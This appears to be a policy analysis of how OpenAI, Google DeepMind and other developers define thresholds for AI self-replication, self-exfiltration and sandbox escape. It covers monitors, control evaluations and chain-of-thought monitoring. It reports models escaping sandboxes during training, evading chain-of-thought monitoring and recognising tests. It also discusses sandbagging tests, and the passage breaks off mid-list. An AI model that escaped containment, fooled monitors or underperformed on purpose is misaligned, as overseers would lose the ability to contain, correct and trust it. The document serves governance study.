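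The last item makes this definition much narrower than the one Kinniment and colleagues used in 2023, which required no crime and no harm. A model that paid for its servers with legal freelance work and evaded every attempt to shut it down would meet the 2023 definition, but it wouldn't meet OpenAI's unless it could also do damage on the scale of thousands of deaths. One could read "collectively" as covering the whole list, so that surviving, replicating and the rest would together add up to severe harm. That reading requires less crime but the same amount of harm.

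OpenAI adds that the ability counts "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". This broad wording is useful because it covers both a criminal who orders a stolen model to spread and a misaligned model that spreads unprompted. Testers also do not have to show that a model would replicate without being told to.

The definition ends by requiring that the model be able to do all this "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". OpenAI presumably wanted to avoid counting the same danger twice, since it already has thresholds for hacking and self-improvement. But hacking is an obvious way for an escaped model to get money and machines, and Kinniment and colleagues were especially worried about copies that worked on better versions of themselves. The exclusion singles out a strange subset of the problem for research, because it leaves only a model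 that causes a catastrophe through fraud, ordinary paid work and perhaps manipulation, while mostly not using its programming skills.

The phrase "capabilities tracked" is also ambiguous. It could mean any hacking, or only hacking at the High level, where OpenAI's safeguards begin. The difference matters for a moderately skilled model that spreads by taking over poorly protected computers. Under the first reading, its hacking excludes it from ARA, but it is too weak to meet the cybersecurity threshold, so neither category covers it. Under the second, it counts as ARA. The second reading makes better sense as policy and is probably what OpenAI intended.

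### A response that changes only the category

OpenAI lists a "potential response" for each Research Category:

| Research Category | Potential response |
|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a report on safeguards against misalignment |
| Sandbagging | Test in a way that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability |
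| Undermining Safeguards | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, show that the safeguards hold up against this ability or tendency |
| Nuclear and Radiological | Heighten safeguards, in consultation with the US government |
| ARA | Convert ARA to a Tracked Category |

The response to ARA changes only how OpenAI classifies the risk, while the other responses all affect how it tests a model or protects against it. Reclassification would matter eventually, because Tracked Categories have thresholds and safeguards, but OpenAI has not published a draft of either for ARA and would have to write them after a model had shown the ability. In the meantime, that row doesn't include restricting the model, improving its security or pausing, which were the steps in METR's 2023 worked example.

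The response is also slightly circular. An ability must meet the five criteria to become a Tracked Category. A test in which a model replicated would probably show that the ability can be measured, but it would not by itself provide the mature threat model that OpenAI found missing.

OpenAI also does not say what test result would trigger this response. For Research Categories, it promises to develop threat models, improve measurement and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". Its firmer promise to publish the scope and results of its testing for major deployments covers only Tracked Categories. People outside OpenAI might therefore never learn how close a model had come to triggering the response.

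In OpenAI's defence, a model that could do everything in the definition would very likely also be High in cybersecurity or self-improvement, so safeguards would already apply to it. This argument is fairly persuasive for a model that OpenAI runs itself. It is much weaker for a stolen model, the case ARA thresholds were meant for, because OpenAI could not monitor it. The security controls that OpenAI requires for High models partly compensate for this by making theft harder.

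### Escape as a reason for the cybersecurity threshold

A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". For example, it might run whole attacks by itself on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real attacks. OpenAI then requires security controls that meet its High standard, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment.

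A model meets the Critical threshold if, given tools, it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

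The 2025 revision made the cybersecurity thresholds easier to reach, so it did not weaken every part of the framework. In the beta, a model reached critical only if it could find such flaws "across all software projects", and high required "hardened targets" where the current text requires only "reasonably hardened" ones. A model that could break out by hacking might well trigger these thresholds earlier than it would have under the beta.

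OpenAI mentions escape in the column that explains the harm a High model could do. It warns that models able to bypass its technical safeguards, "such as sandboxing or monitoring services", could compromise its ability to track and mitigate every other risk. This is a good argument for having the threshold, since a developer that cannot contain a model can't be confident in its other tests of that model either. But OpenAI does not include escape in the description of what a model must be able to do to reach High. A model could therefore reach High by attacking well-defended servers in a test without ever leaving its own sandbox, while a model that escaped a badly built sandbox could still fall short.

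OpenAI applies the warning only "in conjunction with" Long-range Autonomy, which it defines as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. This includes successful social engineering where the attack needs it. A quick breakout doesn't require that ability, so OpenAI seems to have had in mind a model that gets past its restrictions and then keeps working around the company's oversight for a long time. This is closer to Anthropic's pathway of running inside the company without authorisation than to a single escape.

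Under Critical, OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the systems that a model might hack, and this presumably includes the machines that hold the weights. A model that can break into many hardened systems unaided could plausibly break into those too, so the Critical threshold restores some of the coverage that OpenAI lost when it dropped self-exfiltration. The beta's test was more direct because it compared the model with OpenAI's actual defences.

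Under the Critical response, OpenAI probably has to both write a standard and meet it before ending the halt. Read literally, the word "specified" requires only that OpenAI write the standard. But the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, and a written standard alone would not do that.

OpenAI says that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. A breakout from a sandbox that OpenAI relied on as a safeguard should count as such evidence, whatever it shows about the model's ability, but OpenAI would be required only to carry out this review.

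The framework's appendix lists arguments OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. One is that the model follows instructions, and OpenAI gives "trying to escape a container" as an example of evidence against this. Another is that the system's design leaves the model no way to act. To check this, OpenAI suggests "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past weaker versions of the real security controls. These evaluations are close to the old weights escape test, but they are meant to show that a protection works. The appendix is illustrative, so again OpenAI has not committed to running them.

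### From test score to decision

Version 2 has two kinds of capability test. Scalable evaluations are automated, and OpenAI gives each an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Deep dives are slower and check whether the automated tests measure the right thing. They can include attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, evaluations by outside parties, or anything else the company's Safety Advisory Group requests.

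The framework does not include the scores that serve as indicative thresholds. This lets OpenAI set and change them without amending the framework, which avoids the trouble Anthropic had when it replaced the tasks named in its first policy. But someone who reads only the framework cannot tell what score would meet a threshold. Indicative thresholds exist only for Tracked Categories, so ARA has none.

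OpenAI puts the results of the scalable evaluations in a Capabilities Report and sends it to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of internal leaders. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. Its determination also "reflects holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so a score above the indicative threshold is not decisive. If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI prepares a separate Safeguards Report, and the group advises whether the protections are strong enough.

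OpenAI Leadership, defined in the framework as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and may act without consulting it. OpenAI writes that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". As at Anthropic, the people responsible for the company's commercial success decide whether its model is too dangerous. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the framework explicitly allows the board to reverse them.

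Version 2 loosened some of the surrounding checks. In the beta, OpenAI said that qualified, independent third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations. It now promises to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" if it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing. The beta also called for testing before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubled. Version 2 focuses on deployments, including those of internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI can also choose to assess a model partway through development if it forecasts severe risk. Timing matters for escape because a model can leave its sandbox during training, before anyone has proposed to deploy it.

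OpenAI also changed how it elicits a model's abilities in testing. In the beta framework, it planned to test versions of a model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, without mitigations. It still tests versions that almost never refuse, with the best available supporting software, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. But it now matches the effort to the access it expects an adversary to have. It gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it plans to release, although a thief could fine-tune any model whose weights they stole.

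The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

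It is less clear than before who does the daily work. The beta had a Preparedness team run evaluations and send a monthly report to the advisory group, leadership and the board. Version 2 assigns roles to the advisory group, leadership and the board committee but doesn't list separate duties for that team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

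### The loss-of-control tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some of what the Preparedness Framework leaves out. It explains how the company meets its obligations under California and EU rules, and it is meant to be read alongside the Preparedness Framework. Its threshold for severe harm is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also has a category for loss of control, which OpenAI describes as including a model evading its developer's controls.

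OpenAI divides this risk into three tiers:

- **Tier 1.** The model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps but falls short of expert humans. It deceives only in narrow situations where the prompt pushes it to.
- **Tier 2.** The model is broadly equivalent to an expert at complex, sustained work. It can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", including monitoring of its chain of thought.
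- **Tier 3.** The model outperforms the best humans on most complex projects and works alone for extended periods. Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

Replication appears only in the examples for Tier 3, where OpenAI mentions a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This is close to acquiring resources and resisting shutdown in the ARA definition, and the example does not exclude hacking. But it describes a very powerful model and is not a separate test. A weaker model that could keep itself running on rented servers would not fit the tier, because it would be far less capable than the world's leading experts.

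The tiers also fit escape awkwardly. Self-exfiltration is not a separate criterion in any tier. The tiers combine general skill with stealth, neither of which is quite the same as escaping. A model that breaks out of its sandbox while engineers watch has evaded its developer's controls, so it falls within OpenAI's description of the risk, but it has hardly shown that it can avoid detection.

How reliably a model must evade monitoring is another matter of judgement. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from late 2026, was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring "in some tests". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quoted this and complained that OpenAI seemed to have no plan to fix it. Thezvi accepted that, for now, monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular escape attempts. Doing better in some tests falls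 short of reliable evasion across a variety of methods, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tests would be enough.

OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except those for risks related to self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. It doesn't attach a particular safeguard to each tier. Instead, it follows a general rule that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, it will not deploy the model until further measures reduce that risk. The document covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, models in internal use that might circumvent oversight.

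In some other respects this document is stronger than the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Anthropic's policy does not require this in every report. OpenAI could use that record to say what kind of escape would lead it to reconsider whether the risks are acceptable.

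The Frontier Governance Framework also sets out how OpenAI responds when something actually happens. OpenAI investigates and contains possible safety incidents and determines whether it must legally report them to the authorities. For models subject to EU law, a serious incident can also require OpenAI to reassess the risks and update its published report on the model. An escape could therefore have formal consequences without moving the model up a tier. Under "insider threats", OpenAI lists both employee screening and running models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections.

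### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, about a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was revising the Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described the plan more mildly, saying OpenAI was looking to "evolve" the framework.

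Version 2 of the framework, published in April 2025, still appears to be current, as no newer version had been found by 1 December 2026. OpenAI linked to it in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, when it designated its first Critical model for cybersecurity. Its November assessments of the GPT-6.2 models, quoted by thezvi, use the same three Tracked Categories and High and Critical levels. This is good evidence but not proof, since a revised framework could keep the old names. OpenAI also published two related posts in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes its safeguards from training to deployment, and *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a starting point for shared industry safety standards.

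In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. A model reached that level before OpenAI published an update, though OpenAI may have made one without publishing it. The expected update mattered because the framework contains detailed security controls for High models but only an instruction to halt for Critical ones.

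OpenAI changed its practices in the meantime. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also introduced monitoring that examines a model's activity as it generates each token, or small piece of text. Automated investigators then look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

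OpenAI requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This pause rule is much closer to a trigger for sandbox escape than anything in version 2 of the framework. It is triggered by what a model has done, applies before release, and does not depend on judging whether the model could replicate or survive on its own. Version 2 would require only a review of the safeguards after the same event.

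## What does Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework say about replication and escape?

Google DeepMind's current Frontier Safety Framework has no threshold for replication, self-exfiltration or sandbox escape. The company set a replication threshold in May 2024 and removed it in February 2025, after Anthropic had dropped its own and shortly before OpenAI did the same. The current framework does have a level for models that understand their surroundings and evade oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. In October 2026, Google reported that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, might be approaching that level.

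### Copies on rented hardware

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024, sets thresholds called critical capability levels in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could expand "its effective capacity in the world" by acquiring resources on its own and using them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents".

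This definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is fairly clean. Unlike the one OpenAI wrote a year later, it requires no crime or severe harm and doesn't explicitly exclude hacking. The word "sustain" rules out a copy that stops running when its first bill is due. "Rents" is odder because, read literally, it rules out a model that spreads by taking over other people's computers, which would be more dangerous. The definition also leaves open whether testers may give the model its own weights. If they may, the level covers a stolen model, but otherwise a model would have to exfiltrate itself to qualify.

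Google DeepMind treated autonomy as a misuse risk. It worried that bad actors would direct an autonomous model, which could do harm in many ways and grow without running short of resources. It left misaligned AI for a later version of the framework and expected to need new tests and controls for it.

Google DeepMind published scales of security and deployment safeguards but had not yet matched them to particular thresholds. Its general rule was that if a model triggered the company's early warning tests before the right safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests, to make sure the model did not reach a threshold without them.

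Google DeepMind aimed to have the first version of the framework in operation by early 2025. On 4 February 2025 it published version 2.0, which removed the autonomy level, so it may hardly have used that threshold.

### Why the autonomy level went

In a footnote to version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind explained that a new section on misalignment covered "most of the advanced risk" that the autonomy level had captured. For misuse, its threat models suggested that replication needed no extra deployment safeguards, and that security at about level 2 on a scale developed by RAND, a research organisation, would be adequate. That was the lowest security level the company recommended for any threshold in that version.

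The new section dealt with AI systems that "purposefully undermine human control". A stolen model that copies itself because the thief told it to is not undermining the thief's control, so only the misuse half of the explanation applies to this case. Google DeepMind has a point about deployment safeguards, which do little once somebody else is running the weights. But its view that fairly basic security is enough assumes that a model's ability to replicate doesn't make a theft much worse. In 2024, the company warned that replication might be "especially difficult to constrain" if well-equipped bad actors supported it. It doesn't explain in the footnote what changed in the threat models.

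In September 2025, the company removed a second threshold that dealt with independent action. This was a cybersecurity level for models that could drastically cut the cost of attacking poorly defended organisations, for example by automating the whole attack. The only remaining cybersecurity level is for models that provide enough help, or "uplift", with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. It may not cover a model that hacks its way out of a sandbox for its own purposes, because such a model is not obviously helping anyone. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not mention sandboxes when it explains its cybersecurity threshold.

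### Instrumental reasoning

In place of autonomy, version 2.0 had two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which broadly means working out what steps would serve a goal. Both depend on two abilities:

- **Situational awareness** is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is deployed. A model might infer, for example, what network it is on, or which of its actions somebody logs.
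- **Stealth** is the ability to "circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". A model might spread a forbidden task over many steps that each look harmless.

A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without additional safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reaches Level 2 if Google DeepMind can't detect or rule out such undermining even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including any notes it writes to itself.

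The safeguard for Level 1 was automated monitoring of the model's chain of thought. In high-stakes deployments, a separate system would check this written reasoning for signs that the model was planning something illicit. In February 2025, Google DeepMind believed that this monitoring was effective at Level 1. It had no safeguard for Level 2, but wrote that it was researching some.

Version 2.0 also explained unusually clearly when a model would cross from one level to the other. The company would rely on a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. One such argument was that the model lacked the ability to undermine control. Another was that monitoring would catch the model if it tried, which the company would check with a "control evaluation", in which a red team tries to defeat the safeguards. If neither argument held, the model had reached Level 2. A test could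 therefore refute the company's case, which is not true of most thresholds of this kind. The result would also depend on the quality of the monitor, so better monitoring could bring the same model back below Level 2.

A model could have both abilities and still be unable to replicate, for example because it can't earn enough to pay for a server. A stolen model that replicates openly on its new owner's orders needs very little stealth. The two abilities matter most in the first steps towards replication, when a model would have to find its weights and get them out unnoticed. They matter just as much for a model that stays inside the company and tampers with its work, the danger Anthropic emphasises. Google DeepMind replaced a threshold about surviving outside the company with one about avoiding detection. The footnote's claim that the new threshold covers most of the old one is true only if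 the main worry is a model acting against its own developer.

### From illustration to tracked level

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025, kept the wording of both levels almost unchanged but described the section as "illustrative only". It set no criteria for accepting the risk and recommended no security level. Chain-of-thought monitoring became "one possible mitigation" that "may be applied" in high-stakes internal use. Version 3.0 also dropped the account of the two safety cases. For the next seven months, a model could have reached either level without failing any stated condition for release.

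Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) took effect on 17 April 2026. It was still the latest on the company's list of versions in July, and the company's October report on Argon uses the terms it introduced. Version 3.1 made Level 1 the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" Tracked Capability Level. Tracked levels are a new kind of threshold for "significant but not severe" harm, below the critical levels for severe harm.

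| Version | Closest threshold to replication or escape | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Autonomy level 1 | Hold deployment or development, or take other precautions, if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2 | Monitor the chain of thought at Level 1; research safeguards for Level 2 |
| 3.0, September 2025 | The same two levels, as illustrations | Possibly monitor the chain of thought; no criteria for accepting the risk |
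| 3.1, April 2026 | Stealth and Situational Awareness | Assess the remaining risk periodically; add safeguards if it is unacceptable |

The level therefore moved to a lower class, but the framework added commitments for models that reach it. Google DeepMind promises to periodically assess the misalignment risk that remains after safeguards, including the risk from high-risk internal uses such as building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. If the company finds the internal risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards, and it again gives chain-of-thought monitoring as an example.

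The company can accept the risk of misalignment in deployment if it judges either that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. The second route relies heavily on assessing propensity, which is harder to test than ability.

These conditions cover external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, but the framework exempts further development. The glossary defines internal deployment as a release to Google employees, which doesn't obviously include a model that engineers are still training or testing. The exemption matters for sandbox escape because Gemini models broke out during training or testing, according to a September Wall Street Journal report recounted in Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. The company says it applies safety and security measures throughout a model's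 life, but it doesn't specify which ones a model at this level needs during training.

Google DeepMind also dropped Level 2. The next thresholds after the tracked level in the same section concern AI research. One is for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other is for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at comparable cost. The company expects misalignment to become severe at those levels. A model that could reliably defeat monitoring but was only a mediocre researcher would stay at the tracked level. The change log records the merger of the misalignment and AI research sections but not the removal of Level 2. The periodic assessments can still take monitoring failures into account, but these failures no longer have their own threshold.

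### "We cannot rule out"

Most of the framework's thresholds describe something a model does. A model reaches the cybersecurity level if it "provides" enough help with attacks, and the lower research level if it "has been used" to speed up AI development. The stealth threshold also depends on what the company knows. A model reaches it if Google DeepMind is unsure whether the model could significantly undermine human control.

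This rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, because the available tests are so weak. If a developer waits for proof that a model can deceive its overseers, that proof may come only when the model deceives them. The burden also gives the company a reason to test well, because an evaluation too sloppy to settle the question should count against releasing the model without further safeguards.

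*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes how a developer might rule out that a model can scheme, which means knowingly pursuing a goal its developer doesn't share while hiding this. It presents tests of stealth and situational awareness, on the reasoning that a model needs both to scheme. The researchers argue that a model that fails the tests is "very likely" incapable of scheming successfully once deployed, and they made this argument for what were then the latest Gemini models. Like the replication tasks of Kinniment and colleagues, the tests support a conclusion only when a model fails them. A model that passes might still be caught at once in a real deployment, but the company could no longer use the tests as evidence that it is safe.

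The framework doesn't commit the company to these tests, or to any pass mark. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the wording "notably vague" and complains that nobody can tell which evaluations would decide the matter. Several of the terms are loose:

- "Rule out" could mean anything from fairly confident to nearly certain. Taken literally, hardly any capable model would ever be below the level.
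- "Basic" oversight is undefined. Evading a keyword filter is much easier than evading a trained reviewer.
- "Additional" safeguards presumably means those beyond the normal ones, but the company doesn't list the normal ones. As its routine monitoring improves, the same model might fall below the level.
- "Significantly undermining human control" might describe a model that copies its weights to an outside server, or might be reserved for something larger. A brief breakout that engineers stop could be read either way.

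So the burden is on Google DeepMind, which also decides when it has met it. Once a model reaches the level, the standard becomes easier to satisfy, because the company only has to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable and no longer has to rule anything out. It acknowledges that its assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis", and says it considers whether safeguards are proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

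### Alert thresholds and the timing of tests

Google DeepMind tries to detect a dangerous ability before a model fully has it. It runs early warning evaluations and sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level. A model that reaches the alert threshold might cross the critical level before the next full round of testing. The company then studies how close the model is and draws up a response plan, which will usually involve the safeguards for that level. If the model turns out to be far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly set, but it raises the same doubts as Anthropic's replacement of its named tasks.

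Alert thresholds apply only to critical levels, so Level 1 lost this formal early warning when Google DeepMind made it a tracked level. The company still uses early warning evaluations to see how close a model is to reaching Level 1.

Google DeepMind has loosened its testing schedule. In 2024, it aimed to test its models each time their effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is a single measure that combines a model's size, data, computing power and progress in algorithms. The company estimated that a sixfold increase meant a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. It planned to design the tests to give warning at least one testing interval before a model reached a threshold. By February 2025, it said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional jump in ability.

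Version 3.1 calls for a full assessment when Google DeepMind first deploys a new model externally. The company may skip it for a small release to trusted testers if it judges that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. Later versions of the model need a full assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable and the company believes that this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To find out, it runs lighter checks on various versions of the model when it completes a round of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its main training.

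A schedule based on release suits escape less well than customer misuse, because a model can escape months before release. Google DeepMind requires a review before high-risk internal deployment of a model that has reached the stealth level, but it sets no deadline for determining whether an internal model has reached that level. It also has no equivalent of Anthropic's 30-day deadline for reporting on riskier internal models. The old schedule, based on compute, would also have covered models that the company never released.

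Google DeepMind has also changed its standard for eliciting a model's abilities. In 2024, it counted any ability that "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning or supporting software could bring out. It now seeks to apply appropriate supporting software, computing power and other aids, based on the threats it has in mind. Like OpenAI's testing, this approach is better suited to a model run by its developer than to a stolen one.

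### Who decides

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three bodies that might approve a response plan: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The wording included "such as" and "and/or", so no particular council had to agree. Version 3.1 no longer names the councils and instead has "the appropriate governance function" decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A new one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating disputes.

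The GovAI analyst points out that this doesn't specify who makes which decision, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI give their chief executives a great deal of power over these decisions, but readers at least know whom to hold responsible. At Google, outsiders can't tell whether the people who judge the risk are also the ones who want to release the model.

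Google may involve external experts "as needed". If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to the public, Google aims to inform the appropriate government authorities. This doesn't cover the stealth level, which is only a tracked level, so the framework doesn't commit Google to telling a government if it concludes that it can't rule out a model significantly undermining human control.

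### Self-exfiltration as a security matter

Google DeepMind treats self-exfiltration almost entirely as a matter of securing its model weights. Since September 2025, the framework's section on AI research has included one sentence about it: "Security mitigations also protect against the risk of the model exfiltrating itself." No version of the framework sets a threshold for a model's ability to exfiltrate itself. The stealth level covers part of this ability indirectly, since a model would probably have to evade oversight to take its weights, but a model that can evade oversight may still be unable to reach them.

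As at Anthropic, security measures against model theft also make it harder for the model to escape, and Google DeepMind can install them without predicting how skilled a model will be. Deciding how strong the measures must be is difficult because that depends on what the model can do.

Google DeepMind's recommended security levels don't closely follow the risk of self-exfiltration. It recommends RAND's level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research and level 4 for one that could automate it, on the condition that the whole industry adopts level 4. For the stealth level, it names no particular standard and recommends only security that it assesses as "adequate", which it may decide on the grounds that other developers protect similar models no better. The strongest protections against a model taking its own weights therefore depend on the model's research ability, much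 as they do at Anthropic.

The company may have escaped models in mind at level 4, the top of the scale. In explaining that level, it warns about what unrestricted access to the weights could give "an actor (or AI systems)" with enough computing power. Version 2.0 did not include the words in brackets. They suggest an AI system holding and using the weights itself, though they could also describe a thief's AI agents.

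Security designed for human attackers is also an imperfect defense against a model that tries to escape. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised its recommendation for the misuse thresholds to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Background checks and ID verification do nothing to stop a model. Round-the-clock threat hunting and processing untrusted inputs in a sandbox might catch one, if it doesn't already have legitimate access to the systems that hold its weights.

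### The verdict on Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a long chapter on loss of control, with an assessment against the tracked level, a broader assessment of loss-of-control risks, and an evaluation of the model's alignment. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the report's central finding that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds, which are the Stealth and Situational Awareness level and the critical levels for cybersecurity and for biological information. Google described Argon as a significant step up from earlier Gemini models in these areas and said it had added safeguards in response.

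"Approaching" is a strange word to use about the stealth level. The framework gives it a clear meaning for critical levels, where alert thresholds detect that a model is approaching one, but tracked levels have no alert thresholds. The stealth level is also defined by doubt, which makes it hard to approach without reaching it. If Google isn't sure it can rule out the risk, it hasn't ruled it out, so on a strict reading Argon has already reached the level. Google might reply that it still has enough evidence to rule out a significant loss of control, but that the margin is shrinking. The distinction seems to make little practical difference here, since Google has already done the kind of assessment that reaching the level would require. It could matter more for a later model if Google used "approaching" as a reason to wait.

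Argon does not appear to have reached the AI research levels, where the stricter safeguards begin. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

Google calls chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques. It avoids training models directly against its monitors, which could teach them to hide their reasoning, and urges other developers to do the same. According to thezvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat the monitoring when motivated to, although its performance on hard tasks then suffers somewhat. It also recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did, and it is unclear how this affects the results.

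Google also monitors its models' actions and has a team that responds to alarms, so it may still catch a model that hides its reasoning. Under version 2.0, the company would have had to show with a control evaluation that its monitoring was good enough, and a failure would have put Argon at Level 2. Under version 3.1, the same failure would be one consideration in a risk assessment.

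## How do other developers and the laws of the EU and California define these risks?

Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have no threshold for replication, self-exfiltration or sandbox escape, though Meta, xAI and Microsoft discuss loss of control. A Chinese framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, treats self-replication as a separate risk with its own limits. Unlike all of these frameworks, the rules in the EU and California also deal with harmful incidents.

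### Five frameworks compared

The American companies set out their thresholds in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. Shanghai AI Laboratory applies the Chinese framework in a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

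| Developer | Threshold for replication or escape | Nearest measurable trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | None; listed as "emerging" risks | Software tasks of two hours or more, plus example scores for honesty and misalignment | Harder tests, then safeguards if the model could contribute to a catastrophe |
| xAI | None | None | xAI goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable |
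| Microsoft | None; loss of control has no levels yet | Several days' worth of autonomous work | Review and safeguards, or a pause if these are not enough |
| Amazon | None | Full automation of AI research | No public deployment without safeguards |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes, for self-replication | A yellow line and a red line | Yellow gives early warning; red is intolerable |

### Meta's tests for evading oversight

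Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026. It uses the term for situations in which people can no longer "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" an AI system that could have significant real-world effects, and have no feasible way to recover that ability. Meta reasons that many of the ways this could happen involve the failure of the same few controls. It therefore sets thresholds for the failure of two of them, its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and its ability to monitor one in operation.

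Meta includes containment in its definition but sets no threshold for it, because it thinks the available tests are too immature to support one. In a section on emerging risks, Meta describes an AI system that gets past the company's boundaries by exfiltrating its own weights or acquiring resources, "including through autonomous replication". It gives self-exfiltration "during evaluation or deployment" as an example, so it recognises that a model could escape before release. Meta thinks getting past these boundaries would fundamentally undermine people's ability to intervene.

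OpenAI gave much the same reason for dropping its ARA threshold. It is only partly convincing, because Meta's tests for evading monitors are also immature and the company expects to revise them. Even a rough test, like the weights escape test in OpenAI's 2023 sample scorecard, would give Meta something to improve.

Meta assesses loss of control in two stages. A model reaches the first, the "capability checkpoint", if it can do any one of the following:

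- consistently complete software tasks, without help, that would take a professional two hours or more;
- selectively change its performance on important benchmarks when testers try to bring this behaviour out;
- carry out a side task that conflicts with its main task, while still doing both well.

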